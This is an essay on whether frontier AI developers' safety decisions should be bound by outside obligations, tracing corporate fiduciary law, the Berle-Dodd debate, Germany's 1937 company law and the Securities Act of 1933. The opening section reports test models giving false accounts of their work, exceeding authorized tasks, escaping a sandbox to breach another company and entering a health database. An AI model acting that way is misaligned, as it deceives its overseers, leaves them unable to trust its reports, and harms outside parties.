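# Whether frontier AI developers' safety decisions should be bound by outside obligation or left to their managers

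## What binds a company's managers and what is left to them

Frontier developers are the handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Their managers make safety decisions, including how to test a new model (a trained AI system), whether to release it, how to guard it against theft, and what to tell the public about its dangers. These decisions come up long before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of November 2026, for example, sets out separate precautions for research, for use inside the company and for public release.

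Company law mostly leaves safety decisions to managers, as it does decisions about products and prices. An external obligation is a duty that someone outside management can enforce. Since 2023, legislators, investors and some AI companies have tried to create more such obligations for AI, but people who agree that the technology is dangerous disagree about how far to go.

### One release decision

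On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain also said that a model that stays strictly within its instructions may give up at the first obstacle, and that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to this than earlier models. Given this trade-off, the test results alone did not settle whether to release the model, and somebody had to decide how much overstepping was too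 much.

Several people and bodies might have a say in a decision like this one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's published plan for handling dangerous capabilities, sets out the inside roles as they stood in April 2025:

- The safety staff test the model and advise. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends a course, but the chief executive or a delegate appoints its members, for one-year terms, and can decide without it.
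- The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision to launch or not, and accepts whatever risk remains.
- The board of directors can demand reports through its Safety and Security Committee, and can reverse the decision.
- Shareholders, in an ordinary company, elect the directors. They do not vote on product launches.
- Courts act only when someone with a right to sue brings a case, which usually means after the event.
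- Regulators receive documents and some incident reports under recent statutes. None of them had to approve the launch.

The published version of OpenAI's framework gave the decision to one executive and allowed the board to step in. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so these internal roles may have changed since.

Managers can use this freedom to slow down or to press ahead. In August OpenAI paused some model work after finding that an upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but outsiders had little means of checking, and neither company needed anyone else's agreement.

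Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approved of OpenAI's decision but thought it "negligent and naive" to leave such calls to any private company. He wrote that users were already promising to switch to Anthropic and that the companies trailing the leaders had strong reasons to push past safety concerns to catch up. By contrast, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks the companies should manage any safety risks themselves.

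Judges and legislators lack the close knowledge of the model needed to make the trade-off Jain described, which supports Sacks's side on grounds other than trust in business. Rules also become outdated quickly. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of OpenAI's framework dates to 2023, and that the company was rewriting it because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. A statute that had copied those thresholds would also need revising, and legislatures work more slowly than companies.

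### What managers owe shareholders

A fiduciary is a person who holds power over someone else's interests and must use it loyally and carefully for that person. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance is a fiduciary, and so are company directors. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, and *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to its company law, describes two duties that directors owe to the corporation and its stockholders.

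The duty of loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of one's own. A director breaks it if she learns at a board meeting that the company needs a plot of land, buys the land first, and sells it to the company at an inflated price. The duty also forbids breaking the law for profit and requires directors to make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the law. Delaware's judges have developed that last requirement into a duty to monitor, which can extend to safety.

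The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before deciding and to read management's reports critically. Courts intervene only for gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful fiduciary would do. A company's charter can also free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty.

The business judgment rule qualifies these duties with a presumption in the directors' favour. According to H2O's *Aronson v. Lewis*, a chapter in an open online casebook, a court leaves a board's decision alone unless the complaining stockholders bring some evidence that the board was uninformed, acted in bad faith, or was serving itself. This leaves directors wide discretion. In the 1968 Illinois case *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, Philip Wrigley, the majority owner of the Chicago Cubs baseball team, had refused to install lights for night games, partly because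 he thought they would harm the neighbourhood around the stadium. A minority shareholder complained that the refusal was losing the team money, but the court would not interfere.

Wrigley's case matters for AI because the rule protects directors whether they hold back a model or launch it. Directors who hold back a profitable model have a good defence against shareholders who wanted the revenue, and directors who read the same test results, discuss them properly and vote to launch have just as good a defence if the launch goes badly.

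When directors injure their company, the right to sue belongs to the company, and the directors control whether it sues. A shareholder can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. *Judicial Review of Shareholder Derivative Suits*, a law-journal note from the 1980s, opens with the case of two top officers of Financial Corporation of America who resigned under pressure during a cash crisis and reportedly took $3 million in severance pay. A month later a shareholder sued to recover the money for the corporation, calling the payments a waste of its assets. The note predicts that the defendants will plead the business judgment rule.

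Many such suits fail early because the shareholder must first ask the board to bring the case or show that asking would be futile. In *Aronson v. Lewis* itself, decided in 1984, a shareholder sued over a consulting contract for a man who owned 47% of the company. The shareholder called the salary of $150,000 a year "grossly excessive", according to H2O, and alleged that this man had personally chosen the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the shareholder still had not shown that asking the board would be futile.

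Some cases do get further, such as a shareholder suit over the Walt Disney Company's hiring and dismissal of its president, Michael Ovitz. In an early ruling, available from the Delaware Courts, the judge wrote that liability for a lack of care is "rare". The complaint still raised a real question, because it suggested that the directors had not exercised any business judgment at all. A board's conduct must look roughly that bad for a suit to get this far. If a board spent an afternoon on GPT-6.1 Astra's test results and then approved the launch, its conduct would not look nearly that bad.

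### Scattered owners and controlling founders

Shareholders own a company and elect its directors, but they still need lawsuits because they don't run it. Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, gave this classic explanation in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), a book from the same years as Berle's dispute with the Harvard law professor Merrick Dodd over whom managers should serve. They found that the two hundred largest American corporations held much of the country's productive wealth, and that each had thousands of shareholders but was run by a small group of managers. The shareholders kept a vote and a claim on the profits, while the managers controlled the property. Economists and lawyers call this the separation of ownership and control.

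Small shareholders do not supervise managers because they would gain too little to justify the work. Suppose someone holds $10,000 of shares in a company worth $500 billion, and months of study and campaigning by this person would raise the company's value by 1%, or $5 billion. The shareholder would gain $100, and the other shareholders would collect the rest without doing any work. Berle and Means observed that people in this position ignore the voting form, or sign it and hand their vote to management. Shareholders who are seriously unhappy can sell their shares.

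The AI companies are set to face this problem. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to offer shares to the public, which Axios gave as one reason their differing approaches to safety mattered.

Unlike scattered shareholders, a founder who keeps most of the votes knows the business and has every reason to pay attention to it. But the founder can also replace any board that gets in the way, and the other shareholders together cannot outvote him or her. Delaware's judges have responded by looking harder at deals in which a controlling owner stands on both sides, and may ask whether the terms were entirely fair to the company. That scrutiny is useful against a founder who sells the company an overpriced building, but much less so against one who releases a risky model, because the founder takes nothing from the other shareholders by doing so and the release looks like any other business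 decision. Better information and stronger voting rights, the usual remedies for scattered owners, do not restrain a founder who already has both.

### Harm to people outside the company

Much of the law on managers' conduct is meant to protect investors whom managers cheat. Such an investor holds a share, can state the loss in dollars, and can turn to courts and agencies with long experience of such complaints. An unsafe AI model may injure someone who has no connection with the company, as a shareholder, a customer or anything else. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, another AI company. People also cannot guard against a risk, or sell their shares to avoid it, if they do not know that it exists. Another experimental OpenAI model got into an Australian health database, and by Jackson's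 account the company apparently took weeks to tell officials there.

A board can be perfectly loyal to its shareholders and still make decisions that are bad for everyone else. Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects to earn an extra $6 billion by releasing a model now instead of fixing it first, but the early release carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, more than the gain. But shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $5 billion. Because that is less than the gain, releasing the model is in their interest.

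Customers also benefit from a release, and the company does not capture all of that benefit, so outsiders also lose something when a release is delayed. Accidents drive away customers and investors well before any court rules, and Jackson noted signs that talk of model safety was already hurting share prices. But these pressures influence managers through their effect on the company's value. Under the ordinary Delaware rule, directors look for the legal and ethical course that produces the best outcome for stockholders, and an injury to a stranger counts to the extent that it costs the stockholders money. OpenAI and Anthropic have both modified this rule by becoming public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people affected and a stated public purpose. This does not by itself give the people affected a right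 to sue.

### Four constraints, four questions

How much any constraint on managers amounts to depends on the answers to four questions:

1. To whom do the managers owe the duty?
2. What does it require of them?
3. Who can enforce it?
4. What follows a breach?

The questions apply equally well to a 1933 securities law and an AI company's 2026 pledge. They also separate four kinds of constraint that people tend to conflate in public debate about AI safety.

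Managers owe a duty to the corporation and, through it, to its shareholders. The duty requires them to be loyal and to make informed decisions, but it doesn't require those decisions to be safe. Shareholders enforce it mostly through derivative suits, in which a director who loses may have to pay the company but pays nothing to the people the model harmed.

Duties to the public come from statute, which sets the penalties, and a public authority usually enforces them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company says it meets two such sets of rules, a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. OpenAI commits to report incidents to the authorities where the law requires it, and to publish material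 changes to the document, with reasons, within 30 days. It also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, although its own staff assess that risk. Statutory duties also constrain directors, who may not have the company break the law for profit.

Under liability after harm, people owe a duty, usually of reasonable care, to those they may injure, and an injured person enforces it by suing for money. No official has to foresee the danger or write a rule about it, and a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. But the victim must prove that the developer's conduct caused the loss, which is hard when a criminal used the model or when the evidence is on the developer's computers. A company also cannot pay out more than it has, as in the invented example above, so liability is probably weakest for the largest accidents, which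 worry people most.

A voluntary promise is the easiest constraint to make and to change. OpenAI once said that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". In April 2025 it revised the *Preparedness Framework*, which allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, says publicly that it is making the change, and keeps its protections stronger than the rival's. This is more guarded than the account in Fortune (2025), which reported that the company would now consider releasing even a model of "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework's conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

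Nobody outside the company has a right to make OpenAI keep that promise. Employees can report a suspected violation, which the company then investigates, and the board can overrule the chief executive. Beyond that, the only penalty for a breach is damage to the company's reputation, unless the company has used the promise to mislead customers or investors, in which case the law on deception may apply. OpenAI also set the bar that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, and could have lowered it in September as freely as it rewrote its release rule in April 2025.

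## Berle and Dodd on whether managers are trustees, 1931 to 1932

Merrick Dodd of Harvard Law School proposed that company managers should serve the whole community as well as their shareholders. In 1932 Adolf Berle, a Wall Street lawyer who taught at Columbia, objected that managers who can rewrite their own promises are asking outsiders to trust them. Both men thought that large companies had obligations to society, but they disagreed about whether managers would honour obligations that nobody could enforce, and about how soon the law should relax its control over managers in the hope that they would.

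### Berle's second test

Berle opened the debate in 1931 with the article *Corporate Powers as Powers in Trust*. State laws and company charters had by then given managers many new powers, such as issuing new kinds of shares, withholding dividends or merging the business into another. Berle argued that managers could use any of these powers only for the "ratable benefit" of all the shareholders, meaning in proportion to each one's stake.

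Corporate action therefore had to be "twice tested". A court would first ask whether the managers had the legal power to act and had followed the correct procedure, and then whether they had used the power fairly, under rules like those that bind a trustee. Berle took the second test from equity, the branch of law through which judges stop people from using their legal rights unfairly.

Suppose a company is worth $100,000 and has 1,000 shares, each worth $100. The charter lets the directors issue another 1,000 shares at any price they choose, and they sell them to themselves at $50. The company takes in $50,000 and is now worth $150,000, but it has 2,000 shares worth $75 each. The old shareholders have lost $25,000 and the directors have gained it. The directors had the power to issue the shares and voted in the proper way, and the company has more money than before, so the sale passes the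 first test, but it fails the second because the directors gained at the old shareholders' expense.

Some courts already applied a rule like this to new stock. Dodd (1932), in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?*, cited cases in which a shareholder could stop directors from issuing shares to change who controlled the company, even if the issue did the company no harm. Berle wanted to turn such rulings into a general principle. Stewart (2010), in *Berle's Conception of Shareholder Primacy*, recounts that he had been working towards it since 1923, with articles on unpaid dividends, on kinds of stock that older contracts had not foreseen, and on large shareholders who used their influence over managers against small ones.

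These were all disputes over money between managers and investors, or among investors. Workers, customers and people living near the factory could not invoke either test.

### Dodd's reply

Like Berle, Dodd wanted to stop managers from diverting profits to themselves, and he agreed with many of Berle's specific rules. But he objected to emphasizing, at that time, the doctrine that companies exist only to make profits for stockholders. He thought public opinion was moving away from that doctrine and that the law would follow.

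Several hundred years earlier, Dodd wrote, the law had treated business as a public profession, and anyone who practised it owed customers adequate service at reasonable prices. Judges later dropped this rule for most trades, trusting competition to prevent extortion, but they kept it for carriers and innkeepers. By Dodd's time it had spread to railroads, gas, electricity and telephones. Since *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), in which the Supreme Court let a state cap the charges of grain warehouses, lawyers had explained these rules by saying that the owners had devoted their property to a public use. Dodd agreed with critics who found the line between public and private property arbitrary, but he liked the idea behind the phrase, that the law permits business mainly because it serves the community.

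Railroads were his best example. An interstate railroad had to provide adequate service, expand when the authorities told it to, charge reasonable rates and treat all customers alike, even where a favour to one of them would have won profitable business. It could not issue new securities, even to its own stockholders, without the consent of a federal board that had to put passengers and shippers first. When several railroads carried a shipment together, the Interstate Commerce Commission could give the weaker ones a larger share of the payment.

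Dodd saw that none of this proved his point, because someone who held the traditional view could accept all these regulations and still say that managers worked only for stockholders, within the limits the law set. Cotton mills might one day face tighter rules than railroads without any change in whom their managers represented.

Dodd's answer depended on who ran the business. If owners managed their own companies, a change in public opinion would directly influence the better owners, who could treat workers and customers better than the law required, and business might become a profession. But the stockholders of large companies were absentee owners, many of whom had never seen the property that paid their dividends, and Dodd found it "hardly thinkable" that they would acquire a professional spirit of public service. Only the managers could, and they needed some legal freedom to act on it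 without first getting every stockholder's consent.

Some managers already described their role as a trustee's. Owen Young, a lawyer who had become head of General Electric, said in 1929 that managers used to be attorneys for the stockholders and were becoming "trustees of an institution". He counted three groups with an interest in General Electric: more than 50,000 stockholders, nearly 100,000 workers, and the customers together with the general public. He put the safety of the investors' capital and a fair return on it first, because without capital the workers would have no tools. After that came fair wages and steady employment, then honest products at a fair price, and last a company that behaved as a good citizen. Young's colleague Gerard Swope had a plan for industry to stabilise the economy itself so that the government would not have to.

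Dodd acknowledged that the wish to keep power gave managers a reason to favor this theory and present themselves as guardians of all. If they represented only the investors, somebody else would have to protect everyone else, and the managers would lose power. He also believed that power over other people's lives tends to create a sense of responsibility in those who are fit to hold it.

Managers were already spending money in line with the theory. The New York Telephone Company had reportedly given $233,000 to charity in three years, including $130,000 for unemployment relief. Courts allowed such gifts only if they benefited the company, for example by creating good will. Dodd pointed out that a gift can earn good will only if the public has come to accept that companies have a right to be charitable.

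Dodd's argument ended with the question of what a company is. If a company is simply its stockholders added together, a manager who gives its money away is giving away theirs, and a trustee may not give away a beneficiary's property. Many lawyers, however, regarded a permanent organised group as a real unit, different from the people in it. On this view managers are fiduciaries for the company itself, and a company can have a sense of social responsibility just as a human business owner can. Dodd conceded that the theory was not enough by itself, since a real unit could still have profit as its only purpose, but he saw no good reason to assume that it did. The traditional rule left no human being able to accept social responsibilities on a company's behalf, and he thought a result that odd required "clear proof".

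### Henry Ford's dividends

The best-known authority for the traditional rule was *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 1919 Michigan case. Henry Ford, the majority shareholder, had stopped paying special dividends. He wanted to keep the money in the company to expand production and cut car prices, and he gave social and altruistic reasons for this. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay out about $19 million, and said that a business is carried on "primarily for the profit of the stockholders".

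In a long footnote, Dodd noted the word "primarily" in the decision, and that the judges condemned directors who would make stockholders' benefit "merely incidental". He also noted that they were careful not to interfere much with Ford's expansion, on the ground that it might turn out to be profitable whatever Ford said about profits. Dodd suspected that they did not want to stop a socially important company from growing. He read the decision to mean that directors could not run a company mainly for people other than its stockholders, but that a company with healthy profits could still look after its workers and customers.

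Gelter reports in *Taming or Protecting the Modern Corporation?* (2011) that modern commentators generally accept this reading. He compares the case with *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, a dispute over stadium lights, in which the court accepted that concern for the neighbourhood might serve the team's long-run interests. He concludes that nobody can really enforce a duty to put shareholders first, because everything depends on how managers explain their decisions; Ford lost largely because he claimed a social purpose.

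The facts behind the Ford case are less helpful to Dodd. The Dodges wanted the dividends to build up their own car company, and Ford apparently hoped to stifle that competitor by withholding them until the Dodges sold him their shares cheaply. He did later buy them out. If that was his aim, his talk of helping the public was a cover for injuring other shareholders, and a court that simply believed it would have helped him do so.

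### Berle's condition

Near the end of his article, Dodd listed reasons his idea might fail. Managers might be too closely identified with profit-seeking capital. Competition from irresponsible companies might make it impractical for public-spirited managers to act as they wished. And a manager told to serve groups with conflicting interests might face an impossible task and acquire "dangerous powers". Dodd said he was asking only whether company law forbade trying the idea, and he did not propose letting workers or customers sue managers who neglected them.

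Berle replied in the journal's next issue. He wrote that Dodd's argument was sound as economics and social theory, and familiar, since Berle had made it himself in 1930. He agreed that the men who controlled large companies were in effect governing industry, like princes. But they did not think of themselves as princes, their bankers and lawyers did not tell them to recognise claims from the community, and no mechanism existed to make them do so. He regarded Young and Swope as brilliant exceptions.

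The duty to shareholders was the main legal restraint on managers at the time. Berle argued that if lawyers weakened it, managers' power would become absolute in practice, and they would press their own claims on the company's income. He refused to give up the emphasis on shareholders until someone offered "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else".

He also thought that managers' treatment of shareholders affected everyone else. He estimated that five to eight million Americans held stock, that many more depended on company securities through insurance companies and savings banks, and that with their families they made up at least half the population. People relied on savings in childhood, sickness and old age, so if managers dealt irresponsibly with them, the public would have to pay for relief. The result would also be what Berle called "economic civil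 war", in which people learned to take what they could get. Workers would strike, consumers would try boycotts, and savers would stop saving or demand support from the state.

Berle treated shareholders' priority as provisional. He thought they might one day be equal with other groups of claimants, or rank below workers, customers and the community. He wanted lawyers to provide for each new interest as it appeared, and to keep the duty to shareholders in force until the new duties were ready. Teubner, a legal theorist writing in 1985, similarly says that Berle and Dodd shared a view of the separation of ownership and control, but differed over how far the law could govern corporate power through fiduciary duties.

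Each man relied on a guess about how managers behave. Dodd thought that professional pride and public opinion would influence managers who had some freedom. Berle pointed to the 1920s, when managers had a great deal of freedom and some used it to build the speculative investment companies that had recently collapsed. The evidence available in 1932 mostly supported Berle.

Berle's condition also creates a problem for his own position, because the duty to shareholders was hard to enforce too. Dodd had observed that modern stockholders struggle to find out what managers are doing, and to do anything effective about it once they know. Berle could answer that a cheated shareholder at least had a right to sue, which workers and customers did not have against a manager who ignored them.

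Dodd's case was stronger in 1932 than it may look now, because the Supreme Court had blocked much of the legislation that could have protected workers and consumers. It had struck down minimum wage laws in 1923, and it did not allow governments to regulate prices outside the public utilities. Voluntary action by managers therefore mattered more. Dodd predicted that these rulings could "hardly long survive", and the Court abandoned the wage ruling in 1937.

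### The figures and the last chapter of Berle and Means

Berle and Means published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* later in 1932. They worked out who controlled each of the two hundred nonfinancial companies in their study. They treated managers as being in control where nobody else held a large block of shares, and set the cutoff at roughly 20%.

| Who controlled the company | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their combined wealth |
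|---|---|---|
| Managers | 44% | 58% |
| People who owned little but used a legal device, such as a chain of holding companies | 21% | 22% |
| Owners of a large minority block | 23% | 14% |
| Owners of most or all of the shares | 11% | 6% |

The remaining 1% were in receivership. So in about two-thirds of the companies, the people in control owned little of the business.

A 1940 government study weakened this finding. Dodd (1942), in a review of *Bureaucracy and Trusteeship in Large Corporations*, reported its evidence that in a large percentage of the two hundred largest companies a family or a close group of associates still held enough shares for control. He wrote that managers at the American Telephone and Telegraph Company answered to no shareholder, but that it was wrong to say the same of nearly all giant companies. A controlling family can dismiss a bad manager without help from the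 courts, but the smaller shareholders may then need Berle's second test for protection against the family.

The book's closing chapter sets out three possible rules. Under the first, the strict rule of 1931, managers would hold all their powers in trust for the shareholders. Under the second, the law would accept that shareholders had given up control and let managers use the companies as they pleased. Berle and Means preferred the third. They argued that shareholders, by becoming passive, had lost the right to have companies run solely for their benefit, but that managers had not gained a right to run them for their own. The claims of both groups should give way to the interests of the community. Managers would become a "purely neutral technocracy", paying fair wages, giving workers security, serving the public reasonably and keeping business stable, even though this would take some of the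 profit from the owners.

This sounds like Dodd, and some readers have concluded that Berle contradicted himself or that Means wrote the chapter. Stewart points out that the book also includes Berle's 1931 article, nearly word for word, which sharpens the contrast. But Berle and Means said that the shareholders' claim should yield only when someone had worked out a convincing system of community obligations and people generally accepted it. Berle had put the same condition to Dodd, but the book explains more clearly what might come afterwards. Berle and Means did not explain who would choose the neutral managers, or who could remove one who turned out not to be neutral.

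### A duty to the community in German law

Germany wrote a duty of this kind into its company law in January 1937. Under Section 70, a company's managing board had to run the business "on its own responsibility", as the welfare of the enterprise and its staff and the common good of nation and Reich required. An English version survives in the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Extracts from the Law on Joint Stock Corporations* (1937) because prosecutors submitted the law as evidence after the war.

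Schlegelberger, Quassowski and colleagues, officials of the Reich Justice Ministry, explained managers' new duty in *Commentary on the Law on Joint Stock Corporations* (1939), written for German lawyers. They still counted the interests of stockholders, as the owners, among the company's interests. But they wrote that the earlier law had served a "purely capitalistic" policy, while the new one rested on the Nazi principle that the community comes before the individual. Managers now had to look after the staff and fit the company's policy into the national economy.

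Shareholders could do little to hold managers to this duty. Before 1937 their general meeting was the company's highest authority and could instruct managers. Under the new law, Gelter writes, the meeting could vote on a business decision only if the managers asked it to. Franz Schlegelberger, the leading official behind the reform, called the meeting a "dethroned king". Shareholders could still elect a supervisory board, which appointed, oversaw and removed the managers, according to a description of German practice in the Mazal Library's copy of the trial record. The board's members could also inspect the books and demand reports, according to an extract of the statute in the Mazal Library, but they could not take over management. Shareholders had little reason to want the board to enforce a duty to anyone but themselves.

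Workers had even less say. The Nazi government had abolished free trade unions in 1933, and a labour law of 1934 made the employer the "leader" of the enterprise and the staff his followers. A labour court, the "social Court of Honor", could strip a manager of this position. According to the officials' commentary, as translated by the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, the supervisory board had to dismiss a convicted manager. But state-appointed labour trustees decided whether to bring a case, so a mistreated worker depended on an official to act.

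The heaviest penalty was dissolution of the company without compensation. The economics minister could ask the Reich Economic Court to impose it if managers grossly violated section 70 and endangered the common welfare, according to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's translation. Shareholders would have lost their property, and probably many workers their jobs, for something the managers had done. The common good could also work in the managers' favour. The officials listed a provision on refusing to give out information among those that gave effect to the common good, according to another page in the tribunal's records.

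All this fits Berle's prediction fairly well. Shareholders lost power over managers, and the intended beneficiaries did not gain any. Only the state could enforce the duty to the community, and a dictatorship decided what the community wanted. But one law under a dictatorship is poor evidence of how such a duty would work in a democracy with independent courts and unions. Section 70 may also have mattered less than one would expect from its wording. Gelter cites the German scholar Arndt Riechers, who rated its practical importance "close to zero" compared with the law's other reforms.

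German lawyers had wanted to insulate managers from controlling shareholders. Many large German companies had such owners, and critics in the 1920s complained that they fought one another, drained companies of cash through dividends and harmed small investors. Appeals to the company's own interest were meant to restrain these owners. In America, where managers already held the power, the same argument was used to defend it. German reformers also borrowed from America. In 1934 Johannes Zahn, who had earned a doctorate at Harvard Law School, recommended the powerful American board as a model.

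After the war Steefel noted in *New German Stock Corporation Law* that the 1937 law had been criticised for favouring managers over shareholders, but thought the criticism debatable. West Germany largely kept the law's division of powers, which shows that a democracy can also limit shareholders' control. In 1965 its parliament replaced section 70 with a provision that stated the managers' independence but named no goal. According to the official report, managers would obviously have to consider capital, employees and the public, and the law had not changed. If parliament could remove the duty from the statute without changing the law, the duty's wording had probably never constrained managers much. In 1976 a further law gave employees' representatives half the seats on the largest companies' supervisory boards, which appoint and dismiss managers. This arrangement is much closer to the enforceable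 scheme that Berle had demanded.

### Second thoughts on both sides

Dodd soon took up the problem of enforcement himself in *Is Effective Enforcement of the Fiduciary Duties of Corporate Managers Practicable?* (1935). Berle's condition invites the same question, since a duty to shareholders is a useful restraint only if somebody can enforce it.

By 1942 Dodd had largely given up the idea of trusteeship for workers and consumers. In his review that year he called his 1932 proposal "rash". He wrote that he had made it when the government seemed to have abdicated in the face of the Depression and left recovery to business leaders. When the crisis deepened in March 1933, the country turned to the government instead. Workers then gained specific rights by statute, and the right to organise and bargain with managers on something like equal terms. New laws, including the securities laws of 1933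 and 1934, also gave consumers and investors more protection.

Dodd now thought it was misleading to call these new relationships a trust. A trustee must seek the largest safe return for the beneficiary. Managers who see a lawful way to raise profits, with no breach of contract and no damage to the company's reputation, must therefore take it for the shareholders' sake. They have no similar duty to raise wages whenever they can. Their duty to workers is to respect certain definite claims, such as a minimum wage.

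Dodd also doubted appeals to conscience. He wrote that a manager will be interested to hear that his subordinates are wasting money, because waste frustrates his own plans. But if the manager hears that he is failing as a trustee and that nobody can compel him to do better, he may reasonably answer, "Why should I?" Dodd was sceptical of publicity as a remedy. The monograph he was reviewing proposed telling shareholders more about their directors, and he replied that facts about the official candidates do not help voters to reject them in what amounts to a one-party election.

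Berle moved the other way. In 1953 the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a manufacturing company's gift of $1,500 to Princeton University. The next year Berle wrote that events had settled their old controversy "squarely in favor of Professor Dodd's contention". In a 1959 foreword he added that this described how the law had turned out, and that he was still not convinced the outcome was right. Gelter reads Berle as conceding more in his later work, where he came to think that managers should accept the responsibility their power brought and warned that the government would have to step in if they did not.

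The legal scholars William Bratton and Michael Wachter offer an explanation, which Gelter accepts, of how both men could change position without much inconsistency. They argue that Berle thought Dodd wrong in 1932 but right later because the New Deal had meanwhile put much of the economy under regulation that could shape what managers did, which made wider discretion less dangerous. On this account, Berle kept his condition and came to think that regulators had met it.

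Bratton and Wachter also argue that in 1932 both men favoured some central planning of the economy, but that Dodd belonged to a camp that wanted industrialists to lead it and Berle to one that preferred the government. Stewart agrees about Berle but not about Dodd. In Stewart's account, Berle's defence of shareholders was itself a plan for spreading economic power. In 1921 Berle had proposed that unions buy companies and distribute the shares to everyone who worked there, from the chairman to the loom-fixers. When middle-class and working-class people began to buy stock in large numbers, he hoped that shareholders' rights would put companies under something like democratic control. In the 1960s the law professor Henry Manne used the same rights to argue for economic efficiency, and his version became the usual meaning of shareholder primacy, the doctrine that managers should put shareholders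 first. Stewart thinks that lawyers who now honour Berle as the doctrine's grandfather overlook his opposition to Manne's version.

### Two masters

Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, and Daniel Fischel, a law professor, gave the best-known modern version of Berle's worry in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991). A manager told to serve both the shareholders and the community, they wrote, "has been freed of both and is answerable to neither". The manager can refuse workers higher pay by citing the shareholders' need for dividends, refuse shareholders dividends by citing the workers, and then spend the money on an expensive new headquarters that neither group wanted.

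Dodd had seen this danger when he wrote of an impossible task and dangerous powers, and Berle had seen it too. Later law and economics scholars usually conclude that managers should serve shareholders permanently and that everyone else should rely on contracts and other branches of law. Berle instead thought that managers could serve other groups once those groups had an enforceable claim.

Courts already enforce some duties owed to several parties at once. A trustee may have to pay an income to a widow and preserve the capital for her children, although the investments that pay best now may be the worst for the children later. Berle's own second test required managers to be fair to preferred and common stockholders, who compete for the same profits. These arrangements work tolerably well because every beneficiary can sue and a judge can compare what each received. The objection is much stronger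 against a duty like the one in section 70, whose beneficiaries had no right to sue.

A right to sue would solve only part of the problem. Widows, children and stockholders all want money, which a judge can count, but it is harder to say how much profit a company should give up for its workers' security or the public's safety. Judges who had to decide this case by case would probably either defer to the managers or start running the business themselves. Under the statutory claims that Dodd came to prefer, a legislature sets the amount beforehand. An inspector can then check a company's payroll to see whether it pays the minimum wage.

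## Disclosure, outside audits and supervised self-regulation in the New Deal, 1933 to 1940

In 1933 and 1934 Congress required companies that sold stocks or bonds to the public to describe their business and finances truthfully, and let buyers sue those that did not. Compliance was almost as easy to check as it was with a minimum wage. Berle had told Dodd that somebody must be able to enforce any new duty. The new laws met that condition, though for the investors Berle was already defending.

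### Paying for a false registration statement

According to vLex's *Liability Under Registration Statements*, a chapter in a legal treatise, a House committee reported that half of the $50 billion of new securities offered in the decade after the First World War had proved worthless. In May 1933 Congress passed the *Securities Act of 1933* to provide "full and fair disclosure" and prevent fraud. A company making a public offering must usually first file a registration statement describing its business, finances and managers. The Federal Trade Commission received these statements until 1934, when the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took over. The SEC can hold up a false or incomplete statement, but it cannot stop a company that has told the truth from selling a bad investment.

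Under section 11 of the Act, anyone who buys the securities may sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable investor. The buyer does not have to show that anybody meant to deceive, and usually need not have read the statement. The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* lists the possible defendants and what each must prove to escape:

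| Defendant | Part of the statement | What the defendant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| The company | All of it | No due-diligence defence is available |
| Directors, other people who signed, and underwriters (the firms that sell the issue) | The company's own text | After a reasonable investigation, they had good grounds to believe it true and complete, and did believe it |
| The same people | Parts that rest on an outside expert's authority, such as audited accounts | They had no good reason to doubt it, and did not doubt it |
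| Accountants, engineers and appraisers who agreed to be named | Only the part they prepared or certified | The same reasonable investigation and belief that directors need for the company's own text |

The investigation must be as thorough as a "prudent man" would make in managing his own property. A director can rely on the auditors for the accounts but must investigate the rest of the registration statement. In 1968 a federal court in New York applied this test to the directors of BarChris, a company that built bowling alleys. One outside director had joined the board about a month before the offering and relied on what his colleagues told him. The court held him liable because he had not checked the statement himself.

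The business judgment rule would almost certainly have protected him, but section 11 puts the burden of proof on the directors, who know what they did and can keep records of it.

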